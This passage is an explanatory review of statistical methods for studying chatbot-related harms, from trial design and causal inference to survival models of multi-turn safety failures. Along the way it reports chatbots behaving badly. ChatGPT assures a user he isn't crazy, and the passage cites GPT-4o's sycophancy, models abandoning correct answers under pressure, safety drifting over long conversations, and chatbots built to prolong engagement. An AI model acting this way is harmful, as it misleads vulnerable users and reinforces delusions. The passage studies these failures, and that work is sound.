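To detect a difference of 0.10, like the one Zhao and colleagues found, a trial needs 1,570 people per group. If loneliness scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the starting score cuts that number by about half, to 800. Allowing for 20% dropout raises it to 1,000 per group, or 4,000 in total. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between the 30-minute and 60-minute groups would take four times as many people, so a trial of this size could detect an overall effect without showing the level of use at which it begins.

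People with a longer limit can also have longer conversations, in which the chatbot's behavior may drift. To separate the effect of conversation length from that of total time, researchers could have the chatbot start a fresh conversation every ten minutes for half of the people in the 30-minute and 60-minute groups. If those people fared better than others with the same limit, the length of each conversation would matter as well as the total time.

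The follow-up should distinguish between people who miss the chatbot and people whose lives have changed. For example, someone from the 0-minute group might return to using the chatbot two hours a day within a week but still see the friends they contacted during the trial. The week-three survey is also useful because answers on day 28 may partly reflect the approaching end of the study.

### When to stop the trial

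A trial needs rules for when to stop one person's participation and when to stop a whole group's. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, but people used it only for technical problems, possibly because they used the chatbot only lightly. If participants use a chatbot for an hour a day, a clinician should also contact anyone who reports suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or, say, two consecutive nights with less than four hours of sleep. The checks must also cover people who give up chatbots, because some may have lost the only thing they confided in.

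An independent board should review the groups' results at fixed points. Checking the data five times at the usual 5% significance level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%, so trials often require much stronger evidence, such as p < 0.001, to stop early. At that threshold, with 1,000 people per group, the board would stop the 60-minute group if 10% had become lonelier by a reliable amount, compared with 5% of the 0-minute group, but would continue if the figures were 8% and 5%. A single suicide attempt would call for an immediate review, regardless of the statistics.

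### The ethics of assigning heavy use

Researchers can reasonably ask healthy adults to chat for ten minutes a day, because the risk is low and nobody knows whether it helps or harms them. Assigning people to chat for 14 hours a day to see who becomes delusional would be unethical, and assigning heavy use becomes less acceptable as evidence of its danger grows. Medical researchers face the same problem with tobacco, so they don't assign people to smoke, but they do run trials that assign help with quitting.

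Intense exposure can raise ethical problems even when use is light. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which a chatbot's agreement could cause harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A participant could act on a sycophantic chatbot's advice after one session, so limiting session time gives little protection. Studies like this need safeguards on the advice, and researchers should tell participants afterwards what kind of chatbot they used.

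Trials that reduce chatbot use avoid the main objection because participants have already chosen how much they use a chatbot, and the researchers only lower that amount. In the four-limit trial, nobody has to use a chatbot more than before. Reduction can still harm people, such as someone with a disability who relies on a chatbot to write emails. Such people should be able to keep using it for that, and anyone strongly attached to a chatbot should be able to cut down gradually.

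The people at greatest risk may never enrol in these trials. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most attached users. Researchers could ask those users to cut back rather than stop, with a clinician's support, but the results would apply only to cutting back by that amount.

Stopping may not undo the harm that chatbot use has caused. Suppose a widower starts talking to a chatbot every evening and stops calling his daughter. If he gave up the chatbot for a month, he might remain just as lonely, because she has got used to not hearing from him. A trial that had people cut back would find no benefit for him, even if the chatbot was the reason he stopped calling. To detect lasting harms, researchers need to follow people for much longer than a month, or start studying new users before the harm occurs.

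## Analysing usage records without mistaking cause for effect

No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to years of heavy chatbot use, so evidence about long exposure has to come from people who chose how much to use a chatbot. If the heavy users are worse off, the chatbot may have harmed them, but reverse causation or confounding could also explain the difference.

### Minutes of use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

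*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, which 981 people completed. The researchers randomly assigned text or voice and the kind of topic, but participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, ranging from 1.01 to 27.65.

People who talked for longer ended the month slightly worse off, even after the analysis controlled for their initial scores. Each standard deviation of daily use was associated with more loneliness (β = 0.03), more emotional dependence on the chatbot (β = 0.10) and less socialising with other people (β = −0.05). These associations are small, and most participants used the chatbot lightly. Over 28 days, the average participant talked to it for about two and a half hours. The heaviest user talked to it for about 13 hours, which is less than Allan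 Brooks averaged in a single day.

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, argue that these results don't show harm. Nobody assigned participants a number of minutes to talk, so lonelier people may have talked for longer. They also object that the analysis predicted final scores rather than changes in scores. In their example, Jonny starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, and improves to 22. He is still lonelier than most participants, so they think his heavy use would count as evidence of harm.

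The objection to final scores is mistaken, because Fang and colleagues controlled for initial scores. Their model has the form

final score = a + b × initial score + c × minutes

Subtracting the initial score from both sides turns this into a model of change:

change in score = a + (b − 1) × initial score + c × minutes

The coefficient for minutes, c, is the same in both. Suppose the average loneliness score was 18 before and after the trial. For someone who started at 32, the model would predict a final score of 18 + 0.877 × (32 − 18), or about 30, using the reported b of 0.877. Jonny scored 8 points lower than that. If he was a heavy user, his result would make heavy use look beneficial.

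The broader worry about reverse causation is still justified, because a questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly and controlling for its score therefore removes only part of the difference between people. If true loneliness doesn't change over the month and chatbot use has no effect on it, the analysis will still produce a coefficient of

false coefficient = r√q × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − r²q)

where r is the correlation between true loneliness and minutes of use, and q is the questionnaire's reliability. With a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.3, the false coefficient is 0.03, the same as the reported one if that is in standard deviations, as Ophir and colleagues read it. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be only 0.01. The loneliness result could therefore come entirely from lonelier people talking more, but only if that tendency was fairly strong.

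By the same calculation, the correlation would have to be about 0.65 to produce the coefficient of 0.10 for dependence, which is less plausible. But the "initial" dependence score was measured at the end of the first week. People who had grown attached to the chatbot by then may have talked to it more in the following weeks, and adjusting for that score may also have removed some of the effect of the first week's use.

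Initial scores can't account for events during the trial either. If a participant's partner left in the second week, she might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, regardless of the chatbot's effect on her.

Ophir and colleagues would prefer to emphasise that participants were, on average, less lonely after the month. But every group used a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot reduced loneliness or whether people who signed up at a low point would have recovered anyway. Ophir and colleagues also caution that the trial doesn't establish safety and recommend assigning duration at random.

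### Why random assignment to voice doesn't help

Participants' minutes of use differed between the text and voice groups, and Fang and colleagues had assigned those groups at random. It might seem possible to use this difference to estimate the effect of minutes. Economists and epidemiologists call something that changes an exposure in this way an instrument, and the calculation is

effect per minute = difference in loneliness between groups ÷ difference in daily minutes

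This works only if voice affects loneliness solely by changing how long people talk. A warm voice might comfort someone in a way that the same words on a screen would not, even in a conversation of the same length.

Suppose that each extra minute of use a day raises loneliness by 0.01 standard deviations, and that voice adds two minutes a day but also directly lowers loneliness by 0.06. The voice group would end up 0.04 standard deviations less lonely than the text group (0.02 − 0.06). Dividing this difference by the two extra minutes gives −0.02 per minute, so longer use would appear to reduce loneliness when it actually increases it.

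A better instrument would change only the amount of use. If a company randomly gave some free users a higher daily message limit, with the same model and features, researchers could compare the two groups' loneliness months later. They would have to include everyone in both groups, even people who never reached their limit.

### Conversations that last because of what they contain

The number of turns in a conversation also depends on what happens in it. In the logs of 19 harmed users that Moore and colleagues analysed, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. If such messages both keep people talking and cause harm, long conversations will be correlated with harm even if length itself causes none of it.

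The evidence that romantic messages prolong conversations is weaker than it sounds. For each message, the researchers predicted how much of the conversation was left, controlling for the message's relative position. A message halfway through a 20-message conversation has about ten messages after it, while one halfway through a 200-message conversation has about 100. If romantic messages were more common in long conversations, perhaps because romance takes time to develop, they would have more messages after them even without prolonging the conversation.

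To separate these explanations, researchers could compare conversations that reached, say, turn 20 with similar content up to that point. If those with a romantic message at turn 20 then lasted longer, researchers would have better reason to conclude that the message kept people talking. The user's mood could still explain both the message and the desire to continue, so randomly varying the chatbot's reply would give stronger evidence.

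Companies also design chatbots to hold people's interest. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) reports that Microsoft judged its companion chatbot XiaoIce by the number of turns per session, which rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. A longer conversation may therefore mean that the user enjoyed it, that the chatbot was more capable, or that the user couldn't stop.

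A more basic limitation is that Moore and colleagues had no unharmed users for comparison. They recruited many of the 19 users through a support group and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

Suppose that 15 of the 19 harmed users had at least one conversation longer than 100 turns. If 15 of 19 similar but unharmed users had one too, the odds ratio would be 1, meaning no association between long conversations and harm. If only 5 of the 19 unharmed users had one, the odds ratio would be (15 × 14) ÷ (4 × 5), or 10.5, even though the evidence from the harmed users would be the same.

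### Surveys that ask everyone once

Surveys include unharmed people, but most measure chatbot use and well-being at the same time. One of the largest, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, covered 20,847 people. It reports that 10.3% used generative AI daily, and that these daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression.

An odds ratio is the same in both directions. In a simple table of daily use against depression, a ratio of 1.3 means that daily users have 30% greater odds of being depressed, and that depressed people have 30% greater odds of using AI daily. Adjusting for age and income makes the groups more alike, but it doesn't show whether the depression or the daily use came first.

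Other surveys have found the opposite association, or none. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for companionship scored 1.2 points lower on the three-item loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9. The difference was 1.6 points among people with few social ties and 0.7 among people with many. Among the 168 companionship users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI tended to be lonelier.

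Companionship may help isolated older people, and daily use may harm some younger ones. It is also possible that older people who find a chatbot comforting keep using it and the rest stop, so that current users are mainly the ones it suits. Smith and colleagues note that most research on companion chatbots relies on small convenience samples or on current users who chose to take part.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic chatbot use directly predicted loneliness, but usage did not. Usage could still affect loneliness indirectly. If heavy use causes someone to lose touch with friends, and that makes them lonely, controlling for the size of their network hides the effect. Researchers should control for what existed before the exposure, not for what the exposure may have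 changed, but they often can't tell the two apart from a single survey.

### Weighting heavy and light users

When researchers know what people were like beforehand, they can make heavy and light users more comparable. For example, a study might start with 500 lonely people, of whom 400 become heavy users and 100 light users, and 500 people who are not lonely, of whom 100 become heavy users and 400 light users. Chatbot use has no effect in this example. A year later, 40% of the lonely group and 10% of the others have a bad outcome, such as depression, however much they used the chatbot.

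Of all 500 heavy users, 170 (34%) have a bad outcome, compared with 80 of the 500 light users (16%). Most heavy users were lonely to begin with, which is the only reason heavy use appears to double the risk.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each person according to how unusual their level of use was for someone like them:

weight = 1 ÷ probability of the person's actual level of use, given their earlier characteristics

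A lonely person had an 80% chance of being a heavy user, so each lonely heavy user gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. A lonely light user gets 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5.

| Group | People | Bad outcomes | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely, heavy use | 400 | 160 | 1.25 | 500 | 200 |
| Not lonely, heavy use | 100 | 10 | 5 | 500 | 50 |
| Lonely, light use | 100 | 40 | 5 | 500 | 200 |
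| Not lonely, light use | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 500 | 50 |

After weighting, half of the heavy users and half of the light users are lonely. The risk is 250 ÷ 1,000, or 25%, in both groups, so heavy use no longer appears harmful.

Weighting can only balance traits that researchers have measured accurately. If a questionnaire misclassified one in five people in each group, the weighted risks would be about 32% for heavy users and 18% for light users. Most of the false difference would remain, even though the analysis had "controlled for loneliness". Company logs contain no loneliness scores, so a company that wants to weight for loneliness has to survey its users before it starts measuring how long they spend chatting.

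Simply comparing lonely heavy users with lonely light users would also have given the right answer here. Weighting becomes more useful when loneliness changes during the study.

### When loneliness is both cause and effect

Suppose heavy chatbot use makes some people lonely, and lonely people then use the chatbot more. In a two-week example, 1,000 people are equally likely to be heavy or light users in the first week. At the end of that week, 60% of the heavy users and 20% of the light users are lonely. In the second week, 80% of the lonely people use the chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of everyone else. The risk of a bad outcome at the end is again 40% for people who were lonely after the first week and 10% for the rest.

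If everyone used the chatbot heavily in both weeks, 60% would become lonely and the overall risk would be 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%, or 28%. If everyone used it lightly in both weeks, the risk would be 16%. Heavy use in both weeks therefore raises the risk by 12 percentage points.

Among the 280 people who used the chatbot heavily in both weeks, 100 had a bad outcome (36%), compared with 40 of the 340 who used it lightly in both (12%). This 24-point gap overstates the effect of heavy use, because people who became lonely were more likely to remain heavy users.

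Ordinary adjustment for loneliness leads to the opposite error, because the first week's use did its damage by making people lonely and the adjustment removes that effect. Among lonely people, the rate is 40% for both heavy and lighter users, and among the others it is 10% for both, so heavy use appears harmless.

Adjusting for loneliness can also create a false link. When people are lonely after a week of light use, the chatbot is less likely to be the reason than it is after heavy use, so more of them may be bereaved or ill. If nobody recorded those problems, lonely light users will tend to do worse than lonely heavy users, and heavy use could even seem protective.

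Marginal structural models deal with both problems. Epidemiologists have used them to study HIV drugs, because doctors prescribed treatment according to how ill patients were, and the treatment then changed how ill they were. For each week, researchers estimate the probability of a person's actual level of use, given their earlier use and their loneliness up to that point. The person's weight is then

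weight = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)

where p₁ is the probability for the first week, p₂ for the second, and so on. In the example, p₁ is 0.5 for everyone, and p₂ is 0.8 or 0.2.

| Use in both weeks | After week one | People | Bad outcomes | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Lonely | 240 | 96 | 2.5 | 600 | 240 |
| Heavy | Not lonely | 40 | 4 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
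| Light | Lonely | 20 | 8 | 10 | 200 | 80 |
| Light | Not lonely | 320 | 32 | 2.5 | 800 | 80 |

The weighted risks, 28% and 16%, are the true figures. Weighting removes the influence of loneliness on the second week's use, but heavy users are still lonelier than light users (60% compared with 20%) because the chatbot caused that difference.

In a longer study, researchers would fit an exposure-response curve to the weighted data, perhaps using total minutes as the measure of exposure. The choice of measure still matters. In the example, only the first week's use causes harm, so a model based on the total number of heavy weeks would wrongly attribute the harm equally to both weeks.

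The weights can become unmanageably large. Someone whose level of use had a 20% chance in each of four weeks would count as 5⁴, or 625, people. Researchers usually reduce such weights by replacing the 1 in the formula with the probability of the person's use given their earlier use alone. They may also cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but reintroduces some bias. If every severely lonely person in a study is a heavy user, weighting cannot solve the problem, because the data contain no severely lonely light users.

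These models also assume that researchers have recorded, week by week, everything important that affects both use and the outcome. A breakup that nobody asked about can bias the result just as it would in a simpler analysis.

### Studies that follow the same people

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They tested whether social chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicted later use.

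Whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Chatbot use may affect a feeling of isolation sooner than it affects the more stable parts of a person's social life. One of the results could also be a fluke, since Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. As PsyPost points out, the findings rely entirely on self-reports.

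*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It found no significant direct link between initial use and later well-being (for intensity of use, the coefficient was −0.03, p = 0.51). It did report an indirect path, in which heavy early use predicted heavy later use, and heavy later use went with lower well-being. But it measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so it can't show which changed first. People whose lives had got worse during the year might have turned to the chatbot as a result.

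The paper also attributes the lower well-being mainly to less time spent with other people in person, but its own estimates, taken at face value, imply that this explains about a quarter of the association. The path from intense later use through in-person contact to well-being was −0.02, while −0.06 remained after accounting for that contact. Although the −0.06 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), it can't be treated as zero.

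Feeling supported by a chatbot is a different exposure from how much someone uses it, and its effects may conflict. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes three rounds of surveys. Students who felt more supported by chatbots later had more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. But once the model accounted for this path through anxiety, greater support predicted less loneliness, by about 0.9 points for each standard deviation of support. The paper warns against treating any of these links as causal.

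Repeated surveys are more informative when the analysis separates differences between people from changes within each person. *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts* describes a model that does this by dividing each answer into the person's typical level and their deviation from it at that time. Chatbot researchers could use it to test whether someone who usually chats for 20 minutes a day is lonelier than usual after a month of chatting for 60. A lifelong tendency to be lonely can't explain such a change, but a recent event such as a breakup still could.

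This approach needs at least three rounds of surveys, and the gap between them should match how quickly the harm develops. Someone might feel lonely on Monday, talk to a chatbot that night and feel worse on Tuesday. Surveys a year apart can't show the order of those events.

### Health records and early symptoms

Health records can show more serious harms than surveys do, but so far they contain little about how much patients use chatbots. The Danish team searched psychiatric notes for chatbot names, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and found 38 harmed patients. According to PsyPost, the notes of 126 patients mentioned chatbots, and 11 of the 38 had worsening delusions.

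Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase over time in notes that mention potentially harmful chatbot use. More harm could explain the increase, but so could more people using chatbots or more doctors asking about them. Counting harmful cases also doesn't show whether patients who used chatbots more fared worse than patients who used them less, so Fortune (2026) goes too far in describing the study as evidence that increased use may worsen delusions and mania.

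The Vanderbilt study has the same limitation. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* identified 28 cases among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, or 0.013%. It suggests that this agrees with OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, but the first figure counts documented cases among patients over more than three years, while the second counts possible signs of psychosis or mania in ChatGPT users' messages in a single week.

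Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, so a constant rate would have produced about 16 cases. The excess is consistent with concerns about GPT-4o's sycophancy, but chatbot use was also growing, and the study can't establish causation, as acknowledged in the paper.

Even if doctors wrote down hours of use, the patients they identified might not be typical. A patient who talks to ChatGPT for ten hours a day is more likely to mention it than one who talks to it for ten minutes. The known cases could consist mostly of heavy users even if the amount of use had no effect on patients' health.

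With consent, researchers could link chat logs to admissions and compare each patient's use in the weeks before a crisis with the same patient's use in earlier months. This would rule out age, family history and long-standing loneliness as explanations for a difference, but not early symptoms. A person entering a manic episode may sleep less and spend the extra hours talking to a chatbot, so use would rise before the admission even if the chatbot had no effect.

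One remedy is to leave out the most recent use, as researchers who study medicines sometimes do. Suppose a patient chats for half an hour a day for 70 days, then for six hours a day in the ten days before an admission. His average over the whole period is 1.2 hours a day. Leaving out the last two weeks reduces it to half an hour, because all the heavy use fell within those weeks, when his first symptoms may already have begun.

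But if a chatbot can bring on delusions quickly, leaving out two weeks of use removes the exposure that did the harm. Within eight hours, ChatGPT was assuring Brooks that he wasn't crazy. Researchers should report results with several lags, such as none, three days, two weeks and two months. A link that remains with a two-month lag is harder to attribute to early symptoms. One that disappears with a three-day lag could mean either rapid harm or reverse causation, and the transcripts may help tell them apart by showing whether strange beliefs or sleeplessness came before the heavy use.

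### When harmed users disappear

People who come to harm may stop answering surveys, and this can hide an effect. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 2,539 people enrolled and 981 finished. *Living with AI Companions* lost 63% of its participants between the two surveys.

Suppose a study follows 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users, and heavy use raises the risk of harm from 10% to 20%. If 60% of the harmed heavy users leave the study, along with 20% of everyone else, the heavy and light users who remain will have almost the same rate of harm.

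| | Harmed at first | Unharmed at first | Harmed who remain | Unharmed who remain | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 200 | 800 | 80 | 640 | 11% |
| Light users | 100 | 900 | 80 | 720 | 10% |

Weighting can also help when people stop answering surveys. If people with rising distress have only a 40% chance of answering the next survey, each one who does answer can count as 2.5 people. This works if those who leave resemble those with the same recorded history who stay, but it fails if someone seems well in one survey and is in hospital by the next. Researchers should therefore ask participants at the start for permission to check their health records.

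People can also stay in a study but stop using the chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI. If some of them left because it had harmed them, comparing current users with current non-users would make their harm look like an effect of not using it. Researchers need to analyse each person's whole history of use.

### Bradford Hill's gradient

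In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. One of them, the biological gradient, is whether the outcome becomes more common as exposure increases. His example was smoking and lung cancer.

A gradient is persuasive when we would not expect the other explanations to produce one, but with chatbots we often would. In the next table, use again has no effect, and the risk is 40% for lonely people and 10% for everyone else.

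| Daily use | Share who were lonely beforehand | Risk of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | 20% | 16% |
| 10 to 60 minutes | 50% | 25% |
| Over 60 minutes | 80% | 34% |

The risk rises steadily because lonelier people use the chatbot more. The same reasoning applies to the coefficients Fang and colleagues reported, which describe a gradient over a narrow range of light use.

The absence of a gradient doesn't rule out harm either. If chatbot use endangers only a small group, average harm may hardly change. Above some level, more exposure may have no further effect, and the relationship can reverse. In the randomised trial of warm and cold chatbots, for instance, people became most attached to a moderately warm one. Hill did not treat any of his nine considerations, which include a gradient, as indispensable.

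A gradient is better evidence when researchers can test it for confounding. They can check whether this month's minutes "predict" how lonely people were a year ago. Chatbot use can't change the past, so a strong link would show that heavy users were already different, and researchers can then check whether weighting the data removes the link. They can also study people who cut down. Former smokers' risk of lung cancer falls below that of people who keep smoking, which is hard to explain by a trait that leads people to smoke. If a new message limit or another unrelated change reduced people's chatbot use, and they became less lonely in proportion to the minutes they lost, that gradient would be much harder to explain by loneliness alone.

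## Fitting the curve and estimating cumulative risk

Even a chatbot that never gets worse has more chances to fail in a long conversation. Suppose that every reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, whether it comes at turn 1 or turn 1,000. The chance of at least one harmful reply is then 4.9% after 50 replies and 63% after 1,000:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

Here n is the number of replies. Cumulative risk rises with conversation length for any chatbot that sometimes fails, so a rise alone is not evidence of drift. To look for drift, researchers need the hazard, which is the chance that a conversation with no earlier failures fails at a given turn. In this example the hazard is 0.1% at every turn.

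### When failures cluster

The formula assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one harmful reply doesn't make another more likely in the same conversation. Real failures tend to cluster. For example, the average could still be 0.1% per reply if all the failures occurred in one conversation in ten, where each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful.

| | Same risk in every conversation | All risk in one conversation in ten |
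|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in 50 replies | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| At least one failure in 1,000 replies | 63% | 10% |
| Failures per affected conversation of 1,000 replies | 1.6 | 10 |

When harmful replies are clustered, fewer people receive any, but each of those people receives many more. That could be worse overall if the affected people are the ones with delusions.

It also makes the hazard seem to fall. The risky conversations fail early, so those that remain are increasingly the safe ones. In this example, the hazard across all conversations drops from 0.1% at reply 1 to 0.04% at reply 100, even though no conversation has become any safer. A falling hazard therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot becomes less likely to fail as a conversation gets longer.

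### Why a short test can pick the wrong chatbot

Now compare the steady chatbot, whose hazard is always 0.1%, with a drifting chatbot, whose hazard is 0.01% multiplied by the turn number. The drifting chatbot has a hazard of 0.01% at turn 1, 0.1% at turn 10 and 1% at turn 100. When the hazard changes, the formula becomes

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

where h₁ is the hazard at turn 1, and so on.

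| Turns | Steady chatbot | Drifting chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| 19 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 12% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 40% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |

After ten turns, the drifting chatbot looks almost twice as safe as the steady one. But it reaches a cumulative risk of 10% at turn 46, while the steady one doesn't reach that level until turn 106. Any test shorter than 19 turns would therefore rank them in the wrong order for users who have long conversations.

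Running more short conversations wouldn't help. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 6,000 ten-turn conversations with each chatbot, and the result would favour the drifting one. With 50-turn conversations, about 240 per chatbot would be enough to detect the difference in the right direction, using a fifth as many turns in total.

With the drifting chatbot, the risk also depends on how people divide their turns into conversations. One conversation of 1,000 turns would almost certainly include a failure, but a hundred separate ten-turn conversations would have a 42% risk, provided that nothing carried over between them. With the steady chatbot, the risk over 1,000 turns is 63% either way.

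### Conversations that end early

In real chat logs, most conversations end because the user leaves, and nobody knows whether the next reply would have been harmful. Statisticians call such conversations censored. The usual way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each conversation only for as long as it lasts:

share without a failure by turn t = product of (1 − failures at each turn ÷ conversations still going at that turn)

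Suppose five of 100 conversations fail at turn 5. Users then end another 45 without a failure, and five of the remaining 50 fail at turn 10. The share without a failure is (1 − 5/100) × (1 − 5/50), or 85.5%, so the risk by turn 10 is 14.5%.

Dividing all ten failures by 100 conversations gives only 10%, which is how often conversations fail in practice, given when people leave. The Kaplan–Meier figure estimates how often they would fail if everyone stayed until turn 10, which is more useful for judging whether long conversations are dangerous.

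The estimate is only accurate if the people who leave would have faced the same risk as those who stay. Someone who came for a recipe leaves after five turns, while someone in a romantic role-play may continue for hundreds, so the people who stay could easily be at higher risk. The true figure could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 45 people who left would have had a failure, to 55%, if all of them would have. Researchers can narrow this range by using what the transcripts show about each user before they left.

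Censoring is less of a problem in simulations, because the researchers decide when conversations end. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which presents a method for training models that process both images and text, uses Kaplan–Meier curves to compare models over ten turns. It defines failure as the first reply to score below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3, and censors conversations that are still safe at turn 10. The choice of 2 is somewhat arbitrary, but the trained model keeps its advantage at the other thresholds tested.

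Calculating the hazard can be useful even over three turns. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested how models respond to users who say they intend to treat themselves. Of 4,000 conversations, 71.6% contained at least one unsafe reply. Among the 2,915 that began with a safe reply, 54% failed at turn 2. Of the 1,350 still safe, 17% failed at turn 3.

This drop could have happened even if models were no more careful at turn 3. The share of initially safe conversations that later failed ranged from 24% for Grok 4.3 to 96% for the worst model, so the weakest models had probably already failed in most of their conversations by then. The user's third message may also have been less provocative.

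About a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2 had a safe one at turn 3. A chart of unsafe replies at each turn would show this as an improvement, but cumulative risk can never fall, because the user has already received the dangerous advice.

### Survival models of chatbot failures

Researchers use survival models to estimate what makes an event, such as a death or a machine breaking down, happen sooner. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied several survival models to conversations with nine language models. After a model answered an academic question correctly, they sent up to eight follow-up messages that tried to get it to change its answer, for example by appealing to emotion or to expert opinion. The event was the model's first wrong answer, and they treated conversations without one as censored.

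They compared two main ways of modelling the risk:

- **A Cox model** estimates how much a factor multiplies the hazard. In its basic form, it assumes that the multiplier is the same at every turn.
- **An accelerated failure time model** estimates how much a factor shortens or lengthens the time until failure.

A sudden change between one user message and the next sharply increased the hazard, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. The effect varied across turns, which violates the Cox model's assumption that it is constant. The accelerated failure time models had much lower prediction errors (about 0.18 on average, against 0.34 for the Cox models), but part of that gap looks artificial. One accelerated failure time model had an error of exactly zero at the last round, which is implausible and may reflect how the measure handles conversations that stop there. The two kinds of model were about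 equally good at ranking conversations by how soon they would fail.

Li and colleagues also report that gradual change over a conversation protects against failure, but this is doubtful. They describe their high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change, and those conversations lasted a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. The protective effect comes from models that also account for the latest change of subject, and a conversation has to survive several rounds before it can accumulate much change.

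One of the models also worked as a warning system. On past conversations, it raised an alarm before the failure in 76% of the 88 that failed, usually two turns ahead, and a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that did not. Most alarms were correct because most conversations failed. If only 1% of conversations failed, as might happen in ordinary use, 96% of the alarms would be false at the same rates.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used a model that makes no assumption about how the hazard changes over time. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an AI agent could take a small reward and end the episode, or wait for a larger one. The model has the form

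log(h ÷ (1 − h)) = αₜ + βx

where h is the hazard at step t, x is a condition such as whether the agent can see what others do, and β is the effect of that condition. Each step has its own constant, αₜ, so the hazard can rise, fall or jump between steps.

Across 84,540 runs, about 17% of agents took the early reward, a virtual marshmallow, and 6.2% did so at the very first step. If the first-step rate had continued, 72% would have taken it by the end, but the hazard over the remaining steps averaged below 1%. Taking the reward is harmless, but the result shows that an early failure rate can greatly overstate later risk.

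Some agents even become safer as they go on, so a new conversation is not always the safest. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) measured agents' safety after up to 20 earlier steps and examined their internal activity. With no earlier steps, this activity resembled that of agents behaving unsafely, and it moved towards the safe pattern as the history grew.

### Curve shapes and splines

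A straight line is the simplest curve to fit, but it can hide a level below which use does no harm or above which more use makes no difference. The same problem arises in studies of people, where the exposure might be minutes of use a day and the outcome might be a loneliness score.

A spline avoids this by joining several pieces of line or curve at points called knots. With one knot at 30 minutes a day, the simplest version is

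loneliness = a + b × minutes + c × minutes above 30

The last term is zero for anyone who uses the chatbot for less than 30 minutes. The slope is b below the knot and b + c above it, so one equation can produce several shapes.

| Shape | b | c | Possible explanation | What a study of light users would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.02 | 0 | Each minute replaces a minute of company | Steady harm |
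| Threshold | 0 | 0.02 | Harm begins when chatting cuts into sleep | No harm |
| Plateau | 0.02 | −0.02 | The chatbot has already replaced all the company it can | Steady harm |
| U-shape | −0.01 | 0.03 | Some support helps, but heavy use replaces friends | Benefit |

If the outcome were well-being instead of loneliness, the U-shape would become an inverted U, because higher scores would then be better.

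Researchers often use cubic curves between the knots to avoid sharp corners, and straight lines at the two ends, where they have data from few people. More knots let the curve follow the data more closely, including its random noise. It is best to choose the knots in advance, since someone who tries twenty different positions is likely to find an apparent "safe limit" by chance.

A survival model can also include a spline. A test of 1,000 turns would rarely produce enough failures to estimate a separate αₜ for every turn. Replacing those constants with a spline gives a smooth hazard curve that can still bend.

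Smoothing can hide an abrupt change, however. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) found that models that seem robust in single-message tests can suddenly stop behaving safely after certain sequences of turns. If a model suddenly becomes unsafe at a different turn in each of 100 conversations, its average safety score will decline gradually. Researchers should therefore plot some individual conversations alongside the fitted curve.

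### The danger of extrapolation

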